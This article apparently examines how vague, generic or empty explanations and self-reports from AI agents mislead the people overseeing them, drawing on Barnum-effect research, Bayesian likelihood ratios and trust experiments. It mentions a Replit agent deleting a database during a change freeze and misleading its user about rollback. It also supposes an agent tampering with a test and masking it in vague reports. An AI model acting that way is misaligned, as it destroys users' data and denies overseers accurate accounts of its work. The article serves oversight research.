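# How vague model self-reports and explanations mislead human overseers

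## Why an empty statement can seem informative

Many language models now work as agents that write code, run commands and operate other software, sometimes for hours at a time. An overseer, either a person or a second model acting for one, has to judge whether the result is acceptable, and the easiest way to find out what an agent did is to ask it. Suppose an overseer asks why an overnight transfer of customer records failed, and the agent replies, "The task was more complex than it first appeared. I made some assumptions that did not hold, and I should have checked intermediate results more carefully." The reply is fluent and apologetic, but it would fit a failed web search or an incorrect tax return just as well, so the overseer learns hardly anything about the customer records.

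Research on such replies combines an old topic in psychology, the appeal of descriptions that fit everyone, with a newer one in machine learning, whether a model's account of itself is any guide to what it does. A self-report is a model's statement about its own behaviour, tendencies or internal state. An explanation gives a reason for one particular output, and it is called post-hoc if the model writes it after the answer. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its answer. These categories can overlap. For example, the reply about the customer records is both a self-report and a post-hoc explanation.

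Overseers use model explanations and self-reports for serious purposes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) mentions debugging, legal and health-critical guarantees, and helping people decide whether to rely on a system's output. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) observes that reasoning traces and post-hoc rationales now serve to justify model outputs in high-stakes fields. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) notes that behavioural tests cover only a small part of the situations a model will meet. Long tasks with many tools are also expensive to stage, so a developer may ask the model what it would do instead of testing it.

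Real answers often mix claims that can be checked with claims that can't. Fortune (2025) reported in July that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a user's database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. When the user, Lemkin, questioned it, the agent mentioned unauthorised commands, panic in response to empty queries and "a catastrophic failure on my part". Anyone with the command log could check the claim about commands, but not the claim about panic. The agent also told Lemkin at first that a rollback would not work, and so appeared to mislead him about his chances of getting the data back. That was arguably the most harmful claim in the exchange, but it could be tested by trying the rollback.

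### Forer's experiment and the Barnum effect

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with personality tests. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) described an experiment on his own introductory class. Thirty-nine students filled in his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a list of hobbies, reading matter, job duties and secret ambitions. A week later each student received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. Every sketch contained the same thirteen statements, most of them from a news-stand astrology book. A quiz on the same day gave Forer an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so that nobody could read a neighbour's sheet.

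The students rated the test and the sketch from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), then marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. The sketch's mean rating was about 4.3, and only five students rated it below 4. The test's ratings were slightly higher. Students accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements, but acceptance varied by statement. Of the 39 students, 38 accepted that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

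Forer's explanation is based on what he called universal validity. Every vertebrate has two eyes, so having two eyes does not help anyone tell one vertebrate from another. Likewise, a statement that applies to nearly everybody does not distinguish one person from another, so a client's agreement with it cannot show whether the test behind it works. The students also misjudged the test. Their opinion of it had no significant relation to the number of statements they had accepted, and the harshest critic, who accepted only five and gave the sketch a 2, still gave the test a 4. Forer also concluded that an overall rating is likely to be more misleading than separate judgments of each statement. An overseer who forms a good opinion of self-reports in general after reading a few agreeable answers is making the same mistake as the students.

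No student in the experiment received a genuine sketch, so the ratings show that people accept a description that fits everyone, but not whether they could have told it from a real one. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed the studies that followed, which repeatedly found high ratings. But when Greene asked students in 1977 whether the sketch described them as unique people, they recognised that it would suit their classmates equally well. In a later study by Harris and Greene, students rated an all-purpose sketch as more accurate but less individual than feedback from an established personality inventory. Dickson and Kelly therefore reject the idea that the subjects were simply gullible. People accept many of these statements because the statements do fit, and because they have nothing else to compare them with. They can honestly say that a description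 is accurate, but that answer is weak evidence that it tells them anything specific to them.

The "Barnum effect" now usually means people's tendency to rate descriptions that fit almost anyone as accurate accounts of themselves. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at Minnesota, proposed it in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956) as a derogatory term for clinical reports that fit the patient largely because they are trivial. He took the name from his colleague Donald Paterson, who spoke of personality description "after the manner of P. T. Barnum", the circus owner whose recipe for success was to have a little something for everybody. Meehl remarked that it is not very illuminating to write that a psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others.

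Later users of Meehl's definition tend to drop its second half. He wrote that in a Barnum report, the non-trivial and possibly wrong inferences are hidden among statements that are safe because of the base rate, meaning that the trait is very common or very rare in the population. The same can happen in an agent's report on its work. Any reader will accept eight sentences about careful planning and the value of testing, and may then accept a ninth, that all the tests passed, because the first eight seemed right.

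He also made the point with arithmetic. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of brain-damaged patients and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the others, in a clinic where one patient in ten has brain damage. Among 1,000 patients it flags 80 correctly and 135 wrongly, so a positive result is right only about 37 per cent of the time. The test is valid in the sense that it flags damaged patients more often than undamaged ones, but a clinician who diagnoses damage at every positive result will make more wrong diagnoses of damage than right ones.

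### From judging oneself to judging an agent

Forer's students judged descriptions of themselves, whereas an overseer judges a description of an agent. A student who reads that he tends to be critical of himself can remember an occasion when he was and recognise the trait. The overseer has no memories of being the agent, so this feeling of recognition cannot be what makes an agent's empty statement persuasive. Dickson and Kelly report that people also accept a personality sketch more readily when it flatters them and when the experimenter labels it as written "for you". Neither influence has a clear counterpart for somebody reading about a machine.

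Memory also protects people from false descriptions of themselves. In Dickson and Kelly's example, almost nobody would accept a sketch that described them as having one brown eye and one grey. An overseer who reads that an agent "checked the backup before deleting the table" has no memory of the event to compare with the claim and must go to the records, if there are any. So the Barnum effect in the strict sense is an analogy for what happens to overseers, which the classroom ratings did not measure.

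In a 1976 study that Dickson and Kelly describe, Schroeder and Lesyk asked outside judges to rate personality sketches for information value and usefulness. First-year psychology students could not tell a genuine sketch from a Barnum sketch, which is general enough to fit almost anyone. Clinical psychology students could, and rated the genuine sketch higher. People can evidently mistake a vague description for an informative one even when it is about someone else, though training may prevent this. It is less clear whether training protects people who judge AI systems, since Jacovi and Goldberg cite 2019 work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts put too much trust in explanations of models.

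### Plausible, faithful and informative

Calling an explanation good can mean several things, two of which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A model that has learned from human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation for it. If the explanation is unfaithful, its persuasiveness makes matters worse, because the judge will act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

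Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation is good can only measure plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction was correct. Language models fit this account fairly well. *Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and found that their explanations of their own outputs largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully match the models' actual reasoning. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, goes further, arguing that such texts are not explanations at all because they do not reflect the mechanical process that led to the output. He calls them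 "exoplanations" because they come from outside that process, but allows that they can still prompt a reader to think critically. Jacovi and Goldberg would resist such an absolute claim. They hold that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

A third property, informativeness, is how much a statement should change a reader's estimate of what the model did or will do. A statement can be informative without being faithful, as another of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented cases shows. A system highlights words in its input as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works, but a user who learns to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation will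 make better decisions. Conversely, "My output resulted from computations on your input" is faithful but gives the user no information.

Statements can fail to inform in different ways, and it helps to have separate words for them.

- A **vague** statement is compatible with so many different facts that almost nothing could show it to be wrong. "Several factors may have affected the result" is an example.
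- A **generic** statement is as true of most other models or cases as of this one. "I was trained on a large amount of text" is clear and correct, and it is equally true of the competitor's model.
- A **placebic** explanation has the form of a reason and adds no information, as in "The upload failed because it could not be completed." Experimenters give people such texts to find out how much of an explanation's effect comes from its form alone.

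Vagueness is fairly easy to spot, but genericness is harder because a generic statement can be precise. Blandfort and Pawar, who found models' self-descriptions to be largely generic, asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, for one exam subject after another. The model answered 0 per cent every time. That answer is exact, and an experiment can prove it wrong. But because it is the same for every subject, overseers can't use it to learn in which subjects the model gives way more often. The answer also isn't specific to this model, at least in the example they print, where the same question about "a capable AI assistant" also produced 0 per cent.

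Precision is therefore a poor test of whether a statement is about its supposed subject. A better test is to alter the thing being described and see whether the statement changes too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 result that a method explains nothing about a model if it gives the same explanation after researchers replace the model's learned weights with random ones. The paper argues more generally that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

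### Measuring how much a statement tells

Probability theory gives informativeness an exact meaning. Say an overseer wants to know whether an agent tampered with a test, for instance by rewriting it so that faulty code would pass. Before reading the agent's report the overseer holds some probability that it did. The report contains a statement. What matters is how probable that statement would be from an agent that tampered, compared with how probable it would be from an agent that did not. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, also known as the Bayes factor, and Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

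posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement | tampered) / P(statement | did not tamper)

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more informative the statement is. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) uses the same ratio to define how diagnostic a piece of information is, and *The Bayes' factor* (Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is the best measure of the value of evidence in court.

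The figures in the following example are invented. The prior probability of tampering is 0.20.

| Statement in the agent's report | Probability if it tampered | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of tampering afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I may take shortcuts when goals are unclear" | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| "I edited the test file at step 14" | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.88 |

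The shortcuts statement raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.265, a probability of 0.21, so the overseer has learned almost nothing. The statement about step 14 raises the odds from 0.25 to 7.5, a probability of 0.88, and the overseer should open the file.

In the example, an agent that tampered has a 0.90 probability of making the shortcuts statement but only a 0.30 probability of making the statement about step 14, because most guilty agents never admit anything so specific. A reader who asks only whether a statement fits their suspicion will therefore prefer the shortcuts statement, even though it is empty. To see that it is empty, the reader also needs the probability that an innocent agent would make it, which is in the next column but not in the agent's report.

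The same calculation applies when a report contains no admission about the test file. The ratio is then 0.70/0.99, and the probability of tampering falls from 0.20 to 0.15. This is weak reassurance because most tamperers would also have admitted nothing. A longer report doesn't make up for weak statements either. Matching the statement about step 14 would take about sixty statements with a ratio of 1.06, and they would have to be independent of each other, unlike sixty variations on "I try to be careful".

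In their wartime codebreaking, Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good measured evidence in decibans. One deciban corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, and Good's *Weight of Evidence* describes it as about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. The shortcuts statement provides only a quarter of a deciban, so a reader who weighed it properly would not notice it.

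People often misjudge how much a statement tells them because they don't consider how likely it would be if the alternative were true. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which Kern and Doherty asked 65 advanced medical students to decide which of two fictitious diseases a patient had. The patient had a fever and a rash, both diseases were equally common, and the students were told that 84 per cent of people with disease A get the rash. Three more figures were hidden under stickers, and each student could uncover one. To use the 84 per cent figure, they needed to know how often disease B causes the rash. Each student did two such problems, and only 11 of the 65 chose the right figure both times. The typical error in such experiments is to ask for more facts about the disease already in mind. These students were judging someone else and had no self-image at stake, so their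 position was closer to an overseer's than that of Forer's class.

However, the failure depends on the set-up. Doherty and colleagues report that people tend to pick the most diagnostic questions when experimenters display both probabilities side by side. The direction of reasoning also matters. In *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, medical professionals and undergraduates overlooked alternative causes when they reasoned from cause to effect, but not when they reasoned from effect to cause. An overseer who starts from the suspicion and asks whether a tampering agent would write such a sentence is reasoning from cause to effect. It is probably safer to start from the sentence and ask what else could have produced it.

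## Experiments that give people empty explanations

Unlike Forer, later experimenters wrote both empty and informative texts and randomly assigned people to read them. In the usual design, one group gets no explanation, another gets a placebic (empty) one, and a third gets one with some content. If people respond better to the placebic text than to no explanation, the improvement comes from its form alone. Any further gain from the informative text must come from its content if the two texts are about equally long and confident, but often they aren't.

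### The photocopier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, called empty reasons "placebic". They suspected that people often respond to the form of a request without taking in its meaning. To test this, an experimenter in a New York university library approached people who were about to pay for copies and said, "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" Some people heard only that. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine, and others heard "because I'm in a rush". In half the conditions the experimenter had 20 pages instead of 5. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

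| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to any request that comes with a reason, until agreeing takes some effort. The advantage of a real reason for large favours was not statistically significant, so the result gives overseers only limited reassurance about the reports that matter most, which tend to concern high-stakes actions. Letting a stranger go first also doesn't show that people believed the stranger's reason, and the study didn't ask what they thought of it.

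The famous 93 per cent depends on very few people. Only five more agreed when given the empty reason than when given no reason. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia, put the difference for small favours at 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. The empty reason's effect was also 33 points larger for small favours than for large ones, but that estimate has a standard error of 19, so the data hardly support the claim that empty reasons help only with small favours. Across both sizes of favour, agreement was 37.5 per cent with no reason, 50 per cent with the empty one and 62.5 per cent with the real one. Gelman collects retellings that omit these details, including one by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted almost any statement in the form of an explanation, although 19 of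 the 25 people who heard the empty reason for a large favour refused.

Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) also tested people at copying machines and did not reproduce it. In its first study, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they had evidently listened to the reason. Folkes's wording and conditions differed from the original, and Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one usually repeated.

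In *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) report knowing of only one published direct replication, a successful one by Key and colleagues. Compared with no reason, the empty reason had an effect of 0.67 standard deviations and the real reason 0.69, though Key's team excluded 34 of their 163 participants. Looser replications produced effects of between 0.15 and 0.43. Heino and colleagues also sent 280 Finnish students daily text messages reminding them to wear a movement sensor. Some of the messages opened with a reason, such as "Because the study wouldn't succeed without your help". Students who got reasons wore the sensor for a median of 4,808 minutes, compared with 4,909 for those who got plain reminders. These reasons were not strictly empty, and some students may never have read them, so the null result doesn't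 clearly refute the effect of empty reasons. Empty reasons probably do sway people in some face-to-face encounters, but less dependably than the textbook version suggests.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

The photocopier study recorded what people did, while Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people how satisfying they found an explanation, which is closer to what an overseer does with an agent's report. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes that study and repeats it with changes. Participants read about a psychological finding and then one explanation of it. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it (the "curse of knowledge"). The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad explanation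 was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Half of the explanations also contained a sentence about brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry that added nothing to the reasoning.

Weisberg's participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones, so they had some ability to recognize empty explanations. But adding the brain sentence raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It didn't change experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

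In the online replication by Väth and colleagues, 430 people gave 1,624 ratings on a scale from −3 to +3. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a surprisingly small gap given that the bad texts were not explanations at all. The averages in Weisberg's data were 0.88 and −0.28. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised the ratings given by people with little expertise, and the effect faded as expertise rose, but the replication found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. Ratings also varied about as much from one psychological finding to another as between good and bad explanations. Even some neuroscientists with years in academia rated a restatement 2 or 3.

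The same researchers had used the curse-of-knowledge item in a lecture course since 2008, where 887 students rated explanations from −2 to +2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad explanation stayed near zero either way. This is the opposite of a seductive effect, but it comes from a single item, and ratings varied considerably between yearly classes. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 people, which found that adding neuroscience slightly improved laypeople's ratings.

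Length and vocabulary can also make an explanation more satisfying. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins had 322 people judge psychology explanations, and people found the longer ones more satisfying. Other studies indicate that length does not fully explain the appeal of neuroscience explanations. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) cites a finding by Giffin and colleagues that people prefer explanations that include an empty label for the thing being explained. An agent that blames a failed job on "state desynchronisation" may be offering such a label, which only renames the failure unless it leads the overseer to a particular log entry.

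### Placebic explanations from AI systems

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people treat empty reasons from software as they treat empty reasons from a stranger. In a laboratory in Munich, 30 people with a background in IT each used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic, or empty, explanations, such as a request for age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten read that the algorithm used these details to calculate figures such as body mass index and minimum calorie intake, and they also saw how certain the system was of its recommendation.

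Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of ten in the placebic group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Eight people in the placebic group also agreed that the explanations had made it easier to understand how the algorithm worked, although the texts contained nothing about this that they couldn't have guessed. Nobody in the no-explanation group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

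Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, and they presented the result as a tendency. The placebic texts were also not quite empty. One told users that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", which is a claim about the outcome, and all four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Real texts may also have produced more trust than placebic ones, since six people in the real group strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebic group. The most durable part of the paper is probably its advice to include a placebic group in the design. A researcher who compares real explanations only with no explanation can't tell whether a rise in trust comes from the content or from the presence of a reason.

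Few researchers have taken that advice, and their results conflict. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews their studies. In a 2021 study by Bingjie Liu, placebic (empty) explanations reduced people's uncertainty and raised their trust when they thought the explanation came from a human, but not when they thought it came from a machine. In a 2022 study of online comment moderation by Lee and colleagues, an empty explanation made a human moderator seem less biased, but not an AI moderator. But Pias and colleagues reported in 2024 that people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when given placebic explanations than when given none.

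People may give the benefit of the doubt to another person but not to a machine. If so, it is hard to say from these studies how they will treat a current agent, which is a machine but apologises and writes "I should have checked".

Some experiments even found that poor explanations lowered people's opinion of a system. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers of very different accuracy, shown with explanations that reflected the classifier, random explanations, or no explanations. Explanations never raised users' reported trust, and they lowered it for the most accurate classifier. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) gave people an image classifier with explanations that made more or less sense to humans. Users underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations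 were less meaningful.

Much of the conflict may come from differences in the explanations used. A random explanation can look obviously wrong, whereas a placebic one such as "the algorithm takes them into account" is true, grammatical and gives no reason for suspicion. Shymanski and colleagues therefore treat random or false explanations as a separate category from placebic ones. But this distinction does not explain every conflicting result. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested "bogus" explanations, meaning plausible but unfaithful ones, in a task where people guessed whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People who received these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people who received none. Participants tended to go with their own intuition about the songs, so a weak explanation may have given them something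 to disagree with.

### The Social Security experiment

A trust rating can't show whether people learned anything from an explanation. Shymanski and colleagues measured trust and learning separately. They recruited 189 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and put 63 in each of three groups. The task concerned Social Security, the American state pension. People who file later get larger monthly payments for fewer years, and marriage complicates the calculation. Participants saw the ages, lifespans and benefit levels of invented individuals and couples, and tried to choose the filing age that would bring in the most money over a lifetime. The correct answers came from an online calculator. Almost none of the participants knew the subject well beforehand.

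Everybody practised on ten scenarios and saw the optimal ages after each answer. One group saw nothing else, while the other two then saw an explanation from an "AI agent". Where the best age was 70, the placebic text was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The informative version, which the researchers call actionable, began "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later" and mentioned the larger monthly payments. A reader can use this reason to solve the next problem too. In a harder case about a married couple, the informative text explained that spousal benefits stop growing at 67, so the spouse with the lower benefit should file then. The placebic text listed the relevant factors but not how any of them affected the answer. Agents often write reports like this, for example by attributing a decision to "the requirements, the existing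 code and the time available".

Ten test scenarios without explanations followed. They contained 18 choices of age, and each year of error cost a quarter of the maximum bonus for that choice.

| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had read informative explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people who had read placebic ones (p = 0.0025), but the benefit was modest, about half a year per choice. Their errors were not significantly smaller than those of people given no explanation (p = 0.073), who could still learn from the correct answers on the screen. The informative group also earned significantly higher bonuses than both other groups.

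The placebic texts did not help. Shymanski and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. The placebic and no-explanation groups performed equally well by this test, but the margin for test error was half a year, almost as large as the whole gap between informative and placebic explanations, so the standard for equivalence was rather loose.

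Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the agent was the same whether its explanations were informative or placebic. An equivalence test with a margin of half a point supported this, though only just (p = 0.048). A developer who collected only these scores would have had no reason to prefer the informative explanations.

The result holds for that measure only. It averaged three statements, two of which were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration with it. Another set of statements was about whether the explanations had helped people understand the scenarios, and those results were inconclusive. The groups did not differ significantly, but they could not be shown to be equivalent either. The choice of question matters, because people who gave higher helpfulness ratings tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.32),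 while enjoyment of the agent had almost no relation to error (r = −0.07). Even helpfulness ratings are a poor substitute for a test, because people who did well tended to credit the explanations whichever kind they had read. Similarly, an overseer may think well of an agent's reports because the project has gone smoothly.

The placebic group was no more satisfied with the practice section than the group with no explanations, which surprised the researchers. The study therefore does not support the idea that any explanation pleases people more than none. It supports the narrower claim that once people have an explanation, their satisfaction may not show whether it is informative. In an earlier study with chess puzzles, the same team found that informative explanations improved test performance more than placebic ones did.

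### Explanations that language models wrote

The nutrition app had no working algorithm behind it, and researchers wrote the pension agent's explanations by hand. Controlling what participants read is the strength of the design, but it means most of these experiments tested text written by researchers, not models' descriptions of themselves. A real agent's report is also messier than a placebo explanation written for an experiment, and the person reading it usually has other evidence about the work.

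In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), the explanations were closer to self-reports because language models generated them. (This is Johannes Langer, not Ellen Langer of the photocopier study.) They were still not self-reports, because they described short logic programs that another system had learned for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. Some language models translated the programs into English, another summarised the translations, and three more scored the summaries for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail.

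The judges scored these explanations above hand-written templates from earlier studies of game playing and algorithm discovery, even though those templates had helped people learn. The researchers then checked the top-scoring quarter by hand. For one of the three teaching tasks, they had to pass over several high-scoring explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit. A model acting as overseer could overrate such explanations in the same way without anyone noticing.

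In the human trial, 144 people learned a strategy for choosing the most informative test. Suppose any one of eight parts may be faulty. A test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no result can give, while a test that separates one part from the other seven yields only about 0.54 bits. Participants scored more points for more informative tests. Forty people learned from feedback on their own answers, 62 also read the generated explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. All then solved problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list.

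The generated explanations gave no advantage over learning alone in any of the three areas, and the differences among the groups were far from significant (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Unlike placebic explanations, these texts were correct and contained the strategy. A text can therefore have content and score highly with a judge, yet leave its readers no better at the task. The learners did not rate the explanations, so the gap is between the judges' scores and people's performance, and the trial can't show whether human raters would have scored the texts as highly.

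A further analysis suggests a reason. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those who read the experts' explanations did about one standard deviation better on circuits than those who learned alone, and nearly that much better than those who read the generated explanations. Ai and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it needs repeating because each group was so small. They think the experts stated the central rule briefly, while the generated texts were well organised but wordy, and took more effort to digest than the problem was worth. The judges' criteria rewarded depth and detail, with no penalty for that extra effort.

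## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

An explanation may be useful to an overseer if it helps them notice that an answer is wrong, even if it teaches them nothing about the subject. To test whether explanations help in this way, experimenters show people a question, an AI system's answer and some kind of explanation, and ask whether they accept the answer. The experimenters know which answers are correct, so they can count how many wrong ones people accept.

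### Why average trust is the wrong measure

Suppose an AI system is right half of the time, and a new style of explanation raises the share of its answers that people accept from 57 to 65 per cent. People are making better decisions if the extra answers they accept are correct, and worse decisions if those answers are wrong. Researchers can't tell which has happened from the overall acceptance rate, or from ratings on a question such as "Do you trust this system?"

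Researchers therefore need to measure separately how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The first rate minus the second, in percentage points, measures how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones. This gap is zero for someone who accepts everything or decides by tossing a coin. An explanation that only persuades will raise both rates by similar amounts, so the gap barely changes, while an informative one will widen it. If half of the answers are wrong, the share of correct judgements is 50 per cent plus half the gap.

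In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers, about 100 per condition, classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answer questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words, and for the law questions it was a short argument written by one of the researchers. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time with the confidence score alone and 88 per cent when they also saw highlights supporting the recommendation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

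Those averages combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to improve people's decisions when the system was right and worsen them when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, the explanations improved decisions by 5 per cent when the system was wrong. Researchers have since moved from highlighted words to fluent text written by language models, and some have begun to test newer models' reasoning traces.

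### Five kinds of explanation for exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer themselves. They gave each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly and four wrongly. Four problems were the same for everybody, and the researchers drew the rest at random. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

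The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a different model's summary of the trace, which resembles what most commercial systems display. A fourth group read a one-sided explanation, written by another model, of why the answer was correct. The last group read a two-sided explanation of why the answer might be correct and why it might not.

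| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% |

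The paper also lists overall accuracy and recall, which here means acceptance of correct answers, and these figures provide a check. Because half of the answers were wrong, acceptance of wrong answers must equal 100 + recall − 2 × accuracy, in per cent. That is about 53 per cent for the answer alone (100 + 60.9 − 107.6), 58 for the one-sided explanation, 52 for the summary, 55 for the trace and 47 for the two-sided explanation. The gaps between acceptance of correct and wrong answers are then about 8, 17, 12, 21 and 21 points respectively. The two sets of figures differ by up to three points, but the order of the conditions is the same.

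Palod and colleagues found that, compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The figures don't really support this, since texts that only persuaded should have raised acceptance of correct and wrong answers by about the same amount.

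Some of the paper's other claims also conflict with its tables. It reports that only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summary did both too. It also reports that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but that share was highest when people saw no explanation.

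The sample is also too small to conclude that traces are informative. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements by about 25 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for accepting wrong answers with a trace runs from 44 to 63 per cent. In a rough calculation from the published rates that treats every judgement as independent, the gap is 15 points larger with a trace than with the answer alone. The standard error is about 10 points, so the true advantage could be zero or large.

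The paper's significance tests compare every other condition with the two-sided explanation. People who read both sides judged more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). However, the raw accuracy advantage over the answer alone was 7.3 points, with an interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0). Neither significant result would survive a strict correction for the table's fifteen comparisons. Two-sided explanations and traces led to almost identical accuracy (p = 0.93). No test compares the trace or the one-sided explanation with the answer alone, which is the comparison required to support the claim "persuasive but not informative".

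Nobody in the study was a reliable overseer. With a trace or a two-sided explanation, people were about 1.4 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. With a likelihood ratio that low, one person's approval was only weak evidence that an answer was correct.

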